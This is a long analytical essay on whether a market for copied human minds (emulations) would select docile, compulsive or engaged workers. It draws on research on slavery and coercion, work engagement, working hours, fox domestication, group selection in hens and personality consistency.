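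As an invented illustration, let output be *E*^*a* × *C*^(1−*a*), where *E* is effort, *C* is care and *a* is the weight of effort in the job. If threats raise effort by 40% and reduce care by 30%, they multiply output by 1.4^*a* × 0.7^(1−*a*). Output rises by 22% if *a* is 0.8 and falls by 20% if *a* is 0.2. Even ignoring the cost of supervision, threats are worthwhile only if *a* is above about 0.51.

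Saccal (2021), in *Efficiency wage (and slavery) efficiency*, puts Fenoaltea's argument in mathematical form and adds a diligent type of worker, for whom threats and rewards work equally well in both kinds of job. Saccal assumes such people exist but does not test the assumption. If they do, an owner who could copy one would largely avoid the problem Fenoaltea describes.

Several of Fenoaltea's historical examples fit the model. At the silver mines of Potosí, in present-day Bolivia, forced labourers carried and ground ore, while the skilled pickmen were all free. In the Colombian Chocó, enslaved miners extracted metal from loose deposits, which took more care than effort, and owners freed many of them. The damage a worker could do also varied by crop. Fenoaltea estimates that a careless or malicious worker on a farm in the American South could ruin about $200 worth of property, a quarter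 of the value of an average slave. In a Roman vineyard, the vines and other improvements in one worker's care were worth at least as much as the worker, so resentment could cost the owner far more. Scheidel (2005) compares slavery in several historical economies and also concludes that its success depended on the kind of work, the incentives and the society's values.

Slave artisans show that owned people could do skilled work. John McDonogh, who ran a construction business in New Orleans, had slaves who were excellent mechanics and built fine houses, and he let them buy their freedom. He turned down an offer of $5,000 for one man who could buy his freedom for $600. Fenoaltea thinks McDonogh was motivated more by philanthropy than by profit, but the bidder was evidently willing to pay far more for a skilled man than for a field hand.

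The promise of freedom could motivate slaves only if they believed it, and an owner who broke it would lose the trust of everyone who heard about it. The owner of an emulation could break the promise and then restore the worker from a copy saved while it still believed the promise. Owners might therefore be able to use rewards as easily as threats, so owned emulations could be more likely to do careful work than Fenoaltea's examples suggest.

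Hansen, an economic historian, argues that Hanson's summary of the research on slavery needs several corrections. Hanson suggested that owners did not convert slaves into debtors either because credit markets failed or, more plausibly, because full control was especially productive on plantations. Hansen points to the well-developed credit markets that financed slave purchases. These markets lent to planters rather than slaves, but their existence still weakens the first explanation. The second agrees with Fenoaltea's account. Hansen also objects to treating indentured servitude as slavery. The distinction would matter to somebody considering a scan, who might accept a fixed term of service but refuse permanent ownership.

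Hanson also said that white men fathered only 1–2% of slave babies and called the subject overrated. Hansen replies that the true figure is unknown, and that as many as 10% of former slaves interviewed by African-American researchers said their father was white. Some owners used their power for sex as well as work, so slavery's survival does not show that it was the most productive way to organise labour.

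In the model in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, coercion always makes workers try harder but always leaves society worse off, because employers spend resources on forcing people to accept terms they would otherwise refuse. An owner can therefore profit from an arrangement that is wasteful overall, provided that the workers produce something worth taking. Fenoaltea notes that owning people would be pointless if labour were so abundant that workers produced no more than their subsistence. Copying pushes the market towards that condition, which supports Hanson's view that slavery would add little profit.

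### Soviet scientists and prison designers

Caplan's example of Stalin's nuclear scientists seems to contradict Fenoaltea, since their work needed great care. According to Hanson, Caplan called the example "powerful" while granting that Soviet and Nazi slaves were normally unproductive. But the leading scientists were not prisoners, and Stalin rewarded them lavishly after the first test in 1949. The bomb also closely followed an American design that spies had supplied. Reproducing a working design takes great skill, but much less exploration than inventing one.

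The Soviet prison design bureaus, or *sharashki*, are a better test. The secret police made arrested engineers work there on aircraft and other weapons. Andrei Tupolev, arrested in 1937 and released in 1941, led the design of the bomber later called the Tu-2 while he was a prisoner. Captives can evidently do original engineering under threat. But the bureaus also offered better food and some hope of release to people who might otherwise have died in labour camps, so the threat came with a very strong reward.

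Tupolev was one of the country's leading aircraft designers before his arrest, and the police had not picked him for his docility. His case supports Caplan's claim that coercion can work for complex tasks, but it gives an owner no reason to prefer a docile engineer to a brilliant one.

### Different minds for different jobs

The best temperament therefore probably depends on the job. If an employer can specify a task and count the results, as with checking invoices, obedience does little harm and reduces the need for supervision. When nobody yet knows the best method, the benefits of independence and openness are more likely to outweigh the drawbacks. A technician who maintains a reactor needs care and goodwill more than originality, and a loyal person may have both. The same market could support compliant clans in some trades and independent ones in others.

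Compliant workers could still outnumber independent ones by a wide margin, because someone has to discover a better method only once before any number of copies can use it. If one independent engineer devised a process that a thousand obedient technicians then ran, Caplan would be right about the technicians, who make up 99.9% of the workforce, and Hanson about the engineer. Owners might also make more jobs routine. The National Humanities Center describes how planters using the gang system divided cultivation into simple tasks that an overseer with a whip could watch closely. Owners of docile emulations would have a similar reason to break up complex jobs wherever they could.

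To settle the factual question, researchers would have to separate temperament from treatment. They could measure obedience, agreeableness, rule-following and loyalty in a large group, then give everyone a task like the lemonade stand under managers whose instructions were sometimes wrong. They would threaten a random half with dismissal and record how much time the managers spent as well as the results. If obedient people found the best strategy as often as others once managers told them to explore, Hanson's objection would be much weaker. If they kept following bad instructions even without a threat, the owners Caplan describes would need other people for inventive work. Researchers would need nearly 800 participants for a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, about four times as many as in Hunter and Cushenbery's first study.

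## Whether the most productive workers love their work

Threats discourage careful work, so an owner would gain a good deal from workers who already want to do the job and don't need to be threatened. Hanson expects the winning clans to consist of such people, and describes them as workaholics who love their jobs. Psychologists treat workaholism and love of work as different traits, and only love of work implies that the worker enjoys the job.

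*Work engagement* is energy, dedication and absorption in work that a person enjoys. *Workaholism* is a compulsion to work, whether or not the person enjoys it. *Intrinsic motivation* is the wish to do a particular task for its own sake instead of for a reward. A surgeon may be engaged in her job, have no intrinsic motivation to write up her notes, and feel guilty whenever she takes a Sunday off.

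### How psychologists tell them apart

The usual measure of engagement is the Utrecht Work Engagement Scale, developed by Wilmar Schaufeli and Arnold Bakker. Employees report how often they have feelings like "At my work, I feel bursting with energy", "I am enthusiastic about my job" and "When I am working, I forget everything else around me". The Dutch Work Addiction Scale, which Schaufeli co-wrote, includes "I feel guilty when I take time off work" and "I feel obliged to work hard, even when it's not enjoyable". To measure intrinsic motivation, researchers ask people how interesting they find a task, or leave them alone with it and time how long they continue without a reward.

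*All Work and No Play?*, a 2016 meta-analysis by Malissa Clark and colleagues, links workaholism to perfectionism, burnout and job stress. It found workaholism generally unrelated to conscientiousness, self-esteem or a cheerful disposition, so an employer who copied conscientious people would not also be selecting for compulsive ones. QIC-WD, a US centre that studies the child-welfare workforce, reports from the same research that workaholics tend to be anxious or guilty, dislike delegating and are very involved in their jobs. Clark told the University of Georgia's news service that workaholism harms both workaholics and the people around them, though some researchers have called it a "positive addiction".

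The psychologist Robert Vallerand similarly distinguishes two kinds of passion. People with a *harmonious* passion choose the activity freely and fit it in with the rest of their lives, while people with an *obsessive* passion have trouble controlling the urge to do it. In studies of drama and psychology students that Vallerand and colleagues published in 2007, both kinds could lead to deliberate practice, which improved performance, but only harmonious passion was associated with greater well-being. An employer who looked only at performance might not notice which kind of passion a worker had.

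### Engagement and performance

Engaged people perform better on average. In 2011, Michael Christian, Adela Garza and Jerel Slaughter pooled earlier studies and estimated a correlation of 0.43 between engagement and how well people did their main tasks. *The Link between Work Engagement and Job Performance* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.37 across 166 samples, and nearly the same figure for each of energy, dedication and absorption. Both overall correlations are well above the revised estimate for conscientiousness, 0.21.

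If the 0.37 correlation between engagement and performance held at the extremes, the best performer among ten billion people would on average be about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in engagement, with only about a 1 in 200 chance of being less engaged than average. That would make Hanson's claim that the winners love their jobs one of his safest predictions about their character.

The true figure is probably lower, because engaged employees may rate their own performance generously and success can itself make a job more enjoyable. Engagement also depends on the job. *New meta-analysis on job demands, resources, outcomes and work engagement*, which covers 119,420 people, gives a correlation of 0.48 between engagement and personal resources, which a copy would largely keep. It also gives a correlation of 0.45 between engagement and resources for development at work, but a copy that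 exists for one day has little chance to develop. If an operator scanned an enthusiastic architect and set her copies to checking door schedules, they might lose much of her enthusiasm.

### Quality, quantity and pay

Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, combined 183 samples totalling 212,468 people. Intrinsic motivation correlated at 0.26 with performance overall, 0.35 with its quality and 0.26 with its quantity. They then added estimates of the effect of financial incentives from an older meta-analysis, to see how well intrinsic motivation and incentives each predict performance when the other is held constant.

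| Kind of performance | Weight of intrinsic motivation | Weight of incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Quantity | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Both together | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Incentives barely predict the quality of work, but they predict its quantity better than enjoyment does. An employer who wants good legal arguments has reason to copy someone who likes making them, while one who wants boxes packed can rely more on incentives.

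The gap may be narrower than the table suggests. Zuzana Irsova and her co-authors pooled economics experiments on financial incentives and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. They found that incentives had only a weak effect, even in the laboratory. If incentives do less than psychologists thought, enjoyment could matter as much as pay, even for packing boxes.

The figures for enjoyment have limits too. About 93% of the people in the meta-analysis by Cerasoli and colleagues were in school samples, and more than half came from a single study. The correlation was higher in the 42 samples of workers, at 0.34. But it was also higher where people rated their own performance (0.37) than where they did not (0.26). Only five studies manipulated intrinsic motivation experimentally, so most of the evidence cannot separate the effect of enjoying a task from the effect of being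 good at it.

Intrinsic motivation also correlated more strongly with performance when rewards depended only indirectly on the work (0.45) than when they depended on it directly (0.30). The 0.45 figure comes from just eight samples, which varied widely, but the difference makes sense, because someone paid for each item has a reason to produce it even when bored. An emulation whose clan will make more copies only if today's output is high has a very direct incentive, so enjoyment might distinguish good workers from bad ones less in such a market than it does now.

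### Working hours and the rested copy

Love of work could also raise output by making people willing to work longer. Hanson's 12-hour workday would come to 72 hours over a six-day week. Humans seem to produce very little extra by working that long.

In *The Productivity of Working Hours*, Pencavel (2014) reanalysed records from British munitions factories in the First World War. A government committee had collected them to find out whether exhausted workers were making more shells. The main data cover four groups, about 210 people, whose average working week ranged from 24 to 72.5 hours. Factories paid most of them by the piece and so kept good records of output.

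Output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. The factory workers produced about as much in 56 hours as in 70. For the same total hours, working on Sunday lowered the week's output by about 10%. Pencavel estimated that six eight-hour days yielded slightly more than seven ten-hour days.

Long hours may have done more harm than the data show, because people whom the work had made ill were absent and so weren't counted. Patriotism may also have kept tired people working. But nobody assigned the hours at random, and not every job shows the same pattern. According to soon.works' *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?*, a study of a modern call centre by Marion Collewet and Jan Sauermann found that 1% more hours a day went with about 0.9% more calls, with no threshold. Many of those agents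 worked part-time, so few would have reached the hours at which output stalled in the munitions factories.

In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), Pencavel explains the pattern by saying that a long week tires people and leaves them too little time to rest before the next one. An operator who restored an emulation to a rested state every morning would avoid this problem.

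Copies would still tire within the day, and restoring a copy more often makes it forget what it has just learned. Suppose a worker slows by 2% of her initial speed every hour and spends the first *c* hours of each shift learning what the task requires. Output per hour of running time is highest when the shift lasts √(100*c* − *c*²) hours.

| Time needed to learn the task | Best length of shift | Average output, compared with a fresh worker who already knows the task |
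|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 2.2 hours | 96% |
| 30 minutes | 7.1 hours | 86% |
| 2 hours | 14 hours | 72% |

Fatigue hardly matters for short, self-contained tasks, because an emulation could start each one from a rested saved state. If a task needs a briefing, a new state could be saved after it, as Shulman suggests, so fatigue would hardly matter for many of those tasks either. But an emulated barrister in the third week of a trial could not go back to a state from before the trial without forgetting what the witnesses said. She would still need real rest, and stamina and absorption in the work would still be advantages in a template for jobs like hers.

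Copying also reduces the running time needed for each worker's leisure. A participant in *Superintelligence 18* doubted that even a very good two-week holiday could make up for ever-longer stretches of work. An emulated clan could send one member on the holiday and make a thousand working copies of her when she returned. The holiday would take 336 hours of running time, or about 20 minutes per copy, and every copy would remember it as if it had just ended. If good holidays make people work better, competition would give clans a reason to provide them.

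### Whether happier people produce more

Bostrom wondered whether joyless or anxious workers would produce more. Two studies tested the effect of mood more directly than engagement surveys could.

Andrew Oswald, Eugenio Proto and Daniel Sgroi (2015) ran experiments in which students added up two-digit numbers for ten minutes and earned money for each correct answer. Some first watched a comedy clip or received chocolate, fruit and drinks. Those who became happier as a result produced about 12% more. They attempted more sums but did not get a larger share of them right.

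Clément Bellet, Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and George Ward followed sales staff at 11 British Telecom call centres for six months and asked them each week how happy they were. Selling more might make staff happier, rather than the reverse, so the researchers looked at changes in mood caused by local weather. Customers were spread across the country, so rain outside one centre should have affected its staff but not the people they spoke to. Happier staff made more sales, mainly because they persuaded more callers to buy and partly because they got through more calls. Oxford University publicised the difference as 13%.

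Gains of this size would decide which copies employers chose, and they are easy to reproduce. An operator could show a worker the comedy clip, save her while she was still laughing, and start every shift from that state. Employers would then select cheerful saved states, whether or not the original person was usually cheerful.

But neither study compared happiness with the moods that Bostrom worries about, such as a steady dread of making mistakes. The students and sales staff differed only in ordinary cheerfulness. Cheerfulness helped in selling, where customers respond to it, and in fast arithmetic, where it raised speed but not accuracy. A firm that needs somebody to check drug doses might still do better with a worrier. The evidence favours enjoyment for some jobs but doesn't settle Bostrom's question for jobs where a rare mistake does more harm than working slowly.

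### How devotion invites worse treatment

Workers copied from people who love their work would not necessarily have pleasant lives. Stuart Bunderson and Jeffery Thompson (2009) interviewed zookeepers and then surveyed nearly a thousand in North America. Many saw caring for animals as a calling. Those with a stronger sense of calling found their work more meaningful and were more willing to give up pay, free time and comfort for it, which made them vulnerable to exploitation by management.

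However, zookeepers with a calling also held their zoos to higher standards and were more suspicious of managers who seemed to neglect the animals. Devotion to the work therefore differs from docility towards the employer. The selfish owner whom Caplan describes could get long hours out of such people, but they might revolt if ordered to cut corners. Owners would want workers who loved the task without caring much what it was for, and the zookeepers suggest that loving the task and caring about its purpose are hard to separate in jobs that people find meaningful.

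Outsiders are also quicker to excuse bad treatment of people who love their work. In studies by Jae Yun Kim, Troy Campbell and colleagues (2020), participants thought it more legitimate to give workers unpaid overtime or demeaning tasks outside their job description if the workers were passionate about their jobs. They assumed that passionate workers would have volunteered anyway, and that the work was its own reward. People who read about an exploited worker were also more likely to assume that he was passionate about his job.

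If pay is already close to running costs, an employer could hardly pay passionate workers less, but could still save on breaks, surroundings and variety, or give them the tasks that other workers dislike most. The public might tolerate this because the workers seemed to want it, and might even take the hardship as evidence that they did. (Whether their willingness would make the treatment acceptable is a moral question for a later section.)

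### Why a market might select compulsion instead

Trials that measure only output and cost would not distinguish engaged workers from compulsive ones, and compulsion has some advantages that present-day workplaces hide.

Much of the harm from workaholism builds up slowly. Burnout, which hurts the employer as well as the worker, takes months or years to develop, so a copy that ends after a day never burns out. Suppose, for illustration, that a compulsive person works 5% harder each day but loses 5% of her output over the years to exhaustion and illness. A study of human employees would find no link between compulsion and performance. An operator who started a fresh copy of her every morning would get the extra 5% without the loss.

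Compulsion to work also depends less on the job than engagement does. Engaged workers seem to need chances to learn and develop, and owners who broke complex jobs into simple steps would remove many of them. Someone who feels obliged to work even when it is not enjoyable would presumably carry on. The meta-analysis by Cerasoli and colleagues also suggests that employers lose less when workers don't enjoy their work if the output can be counted and does not need to be of high quality.

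Some traits of workaholics would count against them. A perfectionist may keep polishing a report that is already good enough, and a manager who cannot delegate is little use to a firm that gives her a thousand subordinates, although she might be willing to delegate to copies of herself. Many people are both engaged in their work and compulsive about it. Janet Spence and Ann Robbins, who developed an early workaholism questionnaire in 1992, called them "enthusiastic workaholics". Hanson's description fits them best, and an employer could choose them without having to decide whether engagement or compulsion made them productive.

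Whether compulsive workers would outcompete engaged ones depends on how the effects of compulsion change over time. Researchers could study this now by measuring engagement and compulsion in a large group of people, then hiring them for a month, giving half of them interesting tasks and half tedious ones, and recording output and errors every day. If compulsive people did best in the first week but fell behind by the fourth, employers who could reset emulations to their first-week state would have reason to copy compulsive people. If engaged people led from the first day even on tedious tasks, Hanson's happy workers would look much more likely.

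To test Bostrom's suspicion, researchers would need a second experiment that randomly assigns people to a cheerful, neutral or anxious mood before they search records for rare, costly errors. If output varies by about 20% from person to person, they would need roughly 700 people in each group for a good chance of detecting a 3% difference.

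## What else changes when tameness or output is selected

Selecting for one trait can change others linked to it, an effect geneticists call a *correlated response*. Animal breeders have much more experience with this than employers do. Since Caplan compares emulations with domestic animals, the breeders' results give some idea of what his docile workers might be like.

### Foxes bred for tameness

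In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia to find out whether selecting for tameness alone would produce other features of domestic animals. Trut, who later led the project, reports in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999) that he started with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia.

When a fox pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The team repeated the test every month until the pup was six or seven months old, in a cage and in an enclosure where it could approach either the person or other pups. The team graded each fox at seven or eight months. Class III foxes fled or bit, Class II foxes let people handle them without seeming friendly, and Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined. In the sixth generation the team had to add a "domesticated elite" class for foxes that whimpered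 for attention and licked people as dogs do.

The team bred only the tamest foxes, which by the 1990s meant 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. It did not train the foxes and kept their contact with people brief. To separate inheritance from upbringing, it swapped newborns between mothers and transplanted embryos, and it attributed about 35% of the variation in defensive behaviour to genes. The tamest class, called the elite, made up 2% of the foxes in the sixth generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut puts the elite at 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70 to 80% of the foxes after 30 to 35 generations.

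The foxes' bodies changed too. After 12 generations, the tame foxes' blood levels of corticosteroids, which are stress hormones, were little more than half those of a control group, and by about the thirtieth generation they had halved again. Their brains contained more serotonin, which is thought to inhibit aggression. Pups first showed fear at nine weeks or later instead of six. White patches appeared in the coat from the eighth to tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and curled tails, and later by shorter legs. But Trut reports that most of these new features remained rare, with frequencies ranging from a few foxes per hundred to a few per ten thousand.

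The institute also bred a line of foxes for aggression. Infobae's *Científicos descubrieron diferencias en el cerebro de zorros mansos y agresivos* (2026) describes a comparison by Cornell researchers of nine preserved brains, three each from tame, aggressive and wild foxes. The tame foxes had fewer neurons of a type that earlier experiments had linked to aggression in mice. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that breeding altered part of how the brain produces aggression. That change would be part of tameness itself, so the floppy ears are a better example of a side effect, if tameness really caused them.

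### Whether tameness comes as a package

Charles Darwin noticed that domestic mammals of many species share features that their wild ancestors lack. Biologists now call these features the *domestication syndrome*. *The “Domestication Syndrome” in Mammals* (Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch, 2014) lists docility, white patches, floppy ears, shorter muzzles, smaller teeth and brains, and more frequent breeding, among other traits.

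They trace the whole set to the *neural crest*, a group of cells that forms along the back of the early embryo and migrates through the body. Some of these cells become pigment cells, and others form parts of the skull, the teeth and the adrenal glands, which help produce fear and stress. On this hypothesis, breeders who choose tame animals favour embryos in which slightly fewer of these cells reach their destinations. The shortage makes the adrenal glands less active, leaves white patches in the coat and weakens the cartilage of the ears.

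Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, dispute the evidence from the foxes. They trace Belyaev's founding animals, which Wilkins and colleagues had called "effectively wild", to fur farms on Prince Edward Island, Canada, where people had bred foxes since the 1880s. Some breeders there deliberately selected for white spots. Photographs from the 1920s show foxes that tolerated being fed and held, and some adult foxes on the island had floppy ears. In 1928 a promoter of the fur trade supplied 65 pairs to start fox farming in Russia.

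Lord and colleagues argue that a trait belongs to the syndrome only if it passes three tests. It must appear or spread quickly when selection for tameness begins, it must be significantly more common in the selected population, and within that population the tamer animals must be more likely to have it. They collected these frequencies from earlier reports on the Siberian foxes:

| Trait | Foxes bred for tameness | Unselected foxes |
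|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

The first two differences look large, but both populations descend from few animals, so chance alone could have made a rare gene common in one of them. Lord and colleagues found no data on whether the spotted foxes in the tame line were tamer than the others. This third test matters most to an employer choosing a template, who picks an individual and needs to know which traits occur together in the same person.

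Everyone in this dispute accepts that the foxes' behaviour changed. Kukekova (2012) noted that most farm foxes still reacted to people with fear and aggression after a century in captivity. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020), a reply to Lord and colleagues, calls their tests too strict and defends a small core of shared traits, but agrees there is little evidence that the same genes produce tameness and the other traits. Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021), in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, reject the neural crest as a unified explanation. A preliminary study of skulls, *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, found that farmed foxes of both kinds differed more from wild foxes than from each other, which suggests that much of the change in skull shape came before Belyaev's experiment.

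Newer work has not settled the matter. *Tracking domestication signals across populations of North American raccoons* (Apostolov, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) used photographs from the public to show that urban raccoons have shorter snouts than rural ones. This fits the syndrome, but photographs cannot show whether the shorter-snouted raccoons are tamer. *Selection for Tameness in Red Junglefowl Recapitulates Genetic Loci* reports that breeding the chicken's wild ancestor for tameness involved some of the gene regions associated with brain composition in domestic chickens. But bluewin's *Dog brains shrank by half in the course of domestication* (2026) describes a study of 207 skulls in which Ice Age dogs had brains about as large as wolves'. Dogs' brains were 46% smaller by 5,000 years ago, when their bodies were smaller too. If dogs were already tame in the Ice Age, small brains fail the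 first of Lord and colleagues' tests.

The link between temperament and appearance is therefore doubtful, but the evidence that selection for tameness changes fear and stress is much stronger. Further support comes from mice, which had more of the hormone oxytocin in their blood after 27 generations of selection for approaching a human hand, according to *Increased abundance of Limosilactobacillus reuteri in the gut*. An employer of emulations might care a great deal if calm, friendly workers were also slow to notice danger, but would not care about changes in ears or coats.

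### From a herd to a single template

The *breeder's equation* predicts how much one generation of selection changes a trait:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

*S* is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and the average of their whole generation. *R* is the resulting change in the average of the next generation. *h*² is the heritability, the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences parents reliably pass on. If tameness follows a bell curve, breeding from the tamest 4 or 5% of males and 20% of females makes *S* about 1.75 standard deviations. With a heritability of 0.35, the next generation would be about 0.6 standard deviations tamer. Ten generations would add about 6 standard deviations if the herd's variation and heritability stayed the same, but both would probably fall.

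A second formula gives the correlated response, the change that selection on trait 1 causes in trait 2:

*CR*₂ = *i* × *h*₁ × *h*₂ × *g* × *σ*₂

Here *i* is *S* in standard deviations of trait 1, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the square roots of the two heritabilities, and *σ*₂ is the standard deviation of trait 2. The genetic correlation, *g*, measures how far the same inherited differences affect both traits. If both heritabilities are 0.35 and *g* is 0.3, the selection in the fox experiment would move trait 2 by about 0.18 standard deviations per generation.

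Under the formula, selecting in opposite directions should move trait 2 in opposite directions. But MRI scans by Erin Hecht and her colleagues, described in the Harvard Gazette (2021), showed larger brains and more grey matter in both the tame and the aggressive foxes than in the control group. Chance may have played a part, or strong selection on any response to people may enlarge the brain. Either way, the tame foxes' larger brains are poor evidence of a genetic link between tameness and brain size.

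Unlike the cases above, copying involves no breeding. No genes recombine and no embryo develops, so the neural crest could not produce side effects in a copied adult. The copy has all the original's traits, whether they came from genes or from experience. Copies of the tamest fox in a thousand would all be about 3.2 standard deviations tamer than average, while two foxes that tame would have pups averaging only 0.35 × 3.2, or about 1.1. Copying has side effects only because traits are already correlated in people, so the ordinary correlation between two traits is enough to predict them, as in the earlier calculation for Hanson's list of traits. A template 3 standard deviations above the mean in docility should on average be 3 × 0.3, or 0.9, above it in any trait that correlates with docility at 0.3. That is higher than about 82% of people, although about one in six people that docile would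 still be below the population mean on the second trait.

The correlation between two traits across people can differ from their genetic correlation. Suppose strict schools make children more docile and less inclined to take initiative, but the two traits share no genes. Breeding people for docility would then leave initiative unchanged, but copying docile people would tend to produce workers with less initiative, because the copies would keep the effects of school.

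Employers choosing from a large pool could also avoid some side effects that breeders with a small herd cannot. If initiative correlates at −0.3 with docility, people 3 standard deviations above the mean in docility are on average 0.9 below the mean in initiative. But Hanson's pool of ten billion people would contain about 13 million who are at least that docile, and the one with the most initiative would be about 4 standard deviations above the mean in that trait. In a pool of a thousand scans, only one or two people would be docile enough, so the employer would have to accept whatever initiative they had. The remaining side effects would come mainly from small pools and from traits that nobody thought to measure.

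The most useful correlations for Caplan's forecast would be those of obedience with initiative, willingness to report faults, vigilance, anxiety and originality. Researchers should also find out whether people who readily obey an employer obey strangers as readily, since a thief could exploit such a worker. They would need to measure behaviour in the general population, because people with jobs have already been selected. About 1,300 people would be enough to estimate a correlation of 0.3 to within 0.05. But fewer than two of them would be at least 3 standard deviations above the mean in docility, so the study could not show whether the relationship holds among the people an employer might copy. To find a hundred people that docile, researchers would have to screen about 74,000.

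Tweaks could bring back side effects of the kind breeders see. The region where the Cornell researchers found fewer neurons in tame foxes is also involved in defence and social behaviour in mice. An operator who suppressed the corresponding cells in an emulation might get a worker who argued less but was also worse at recognising a threat or getting on with colleagues. (Training AI models can have unintended side effects too, as a later section describes.)

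### Hens chosen by the cage

Hanson expects employers to select for output, as poultry breeders have long done. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* reports that the hens that lay the most eggs in a coop also tend to be the nastiest, pecking and cannibalising the others, so breeding from them can lower the total number of eggs. *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress* reports that more than 20 years of selection in one commercial line raised egg production, but deaths from aggression and related behaviour among birds with untrimmed beaks rose about tenfold.

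In 1982 the geneticist William Muir began breeding hens by selecting whole cages instead of individual birds. According to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, he housed hens with the same father together in cages of nine, then kept or rejected each family based on the group's performance. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports that yearly mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Annual output per hen originally housed rose from 91 eggs to 237 because the hens lived longer and laid more often. By the sixth generation, hens in shared cages died at about the same rate as unselected hens that lived alone.

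Muir did not breed a matching line from the best individual layers, so his experiment cannot show by itself that individual selection would have failed. The same review describes a closer comparison in the plant *Arabidopsis*, where leaf area increased when researchers selected groups but not when they selected individuals. Selection for output also does not always increase aggression. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* cites poultry that became less aggressive when breeders selected for juvenile body weight, and pigs that became more fearful and excitable when breeders selected for lean growth. The side effect seems to depend on how the animals achieve the higher output.

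Geneticists therefore separate an animal's *direct effect* on its own output from its *associative effect* on the output of its companions. Workers have both effects too. Suppose a copy of template A produces 110 units a month alone but lowers each teammate's output by 3, perhaps by withholding information. A copy of template B produces 102 alone and raises each teammate's output by 1.

| Team of nine | Output of each A | Output of each B | Team's total |
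|---|---|---|---|
| Nine copies of A | 86 | – | 774 |
| Four of A, five of B | 106 | 94 | 894 |
| Nine copies of B | – | 110 | 990 |

An employer who tested each template alone would choose A. Ranking the members of the mixed team would make A look even better, because A harms its colleagues and so lowers B's results. Yet replacing a B with an A would lower the team's output by 24 a month. With these invented figures, B is the better template for any team of more than three.

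This problem affects the trials described earlier, which would pick templates by each worker's output. They could favour the self-promoting, politically skilled people whom Hanson expects to win, even if some of their success came at their colleagues' expense. The harm would probably be smaller than among caged hens, since a manager can move a bully and colleagues can complain. Employers could also use Muir's method by running teams of copies and comparing their total output.

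But a team of copies of one mind would not show how its members treat outsiders. Muir's hens lived with sisters, and a clan whose members help one another might still undermine everyone else. Testing every pair from a thousand templates would take about half a million trials, which might be feasible, but there are more than two billion trillion possible teams of nine different templates. Employers who could not test the mixture they wanted would have some reason to hire a whole team from one clan, even if its members were slightly less productive on their own.

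## Whether a chosen mind keeps its traits in new situations

An employer can test a template in a few settings, but its copies will work in many others, including some that did not exist during the test. A copy that took instructions cheerfully in a test office might argue with a new manager, or grow bitter after forty years in one job. Caplan's argument depends on the workers staying docile, Shulman's on their staying loyal, and Hanson's on their continuing to love their jobs. Psychologists have disagreed for decades about how consistent ordinary people's traits are across settings.

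### Single acts and averages

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel claimed that a person's score on a trait seldom correlates above about 0.3 with what that person does on any one occasion, and that behaviour in one situation is an equally poor guide to behaviour in another. His evidence included a 1929 study by Theodore Newcomb, who kept daily records of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp, including how much each boy talked at meals. The average correlation between situations was about 0.14 (Mischel, 2004, *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*).

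The *person–situation debate* that followed was about whether character or circumstances better explain what people do. In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of some famous experiments on the power of circumstances into correlations. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter by Funder published by W. W. Norton, lists them. Whether people helped someone in trouble correlated at −0.38 with the number of bystanders and at −0.39 with being in a hurry. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Obedience correlated at 0.36 with the experimenter's nearness and at 0.42 with the victim's isolation. A later review found that the average effect of a situation in social psychology was only 0.21.

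Funder and Ozer replied that character and circumstances predict behaviour about equally well. But neither predicts a single act well, because a correlation of 0.4 leaves 84% of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

Milgram's result is also awkward for Caplan. If people obey more when the person in charge is close by, a template that was docile under close supervision may be less so under an owner who checks on it once every few subjective years. The hurry experiment used students at a seminary in Princeton, who had presumably chosen their career partly out of concern for others. According to W. W. Norton's *The Power of the Situation*, they usually helped the "victim" when they had time and rarely did when they were in a rush. An employer who copied one of them for his kindness, then ran him as a spur with an hour to finish a task, might see little of that kindness.

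In 1979 Seymour Epstein argued that one act is a poor measure of anybody. Mood, tiredness and luck affect each occasion, but over many occasions they largely cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the improvement. If behaviour on single occasions correlates at *r*, averages of *k* occasions correlate at

*r*ₖ = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.2 and *k* = 30, this is 6/6.8, or about 0.88.

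| Occasions observed | Correlation with the average of as many new occasions | Correlation with one new occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

The last column is √(*r* × *r*ₖ), and no amount of observation can raise it above √0.2, or about 0.45. Mischel's limit on predicting single acts is therefore compatible with Epstein's claim about averages. A firm with ten thousand copies checking invoices needs to predict only their average behaviour, but a firm that trusts one copy with the keys to its hardware needs to predict what she will do on a particular day, and a long record of good behaviour is much weaker evidence about that.

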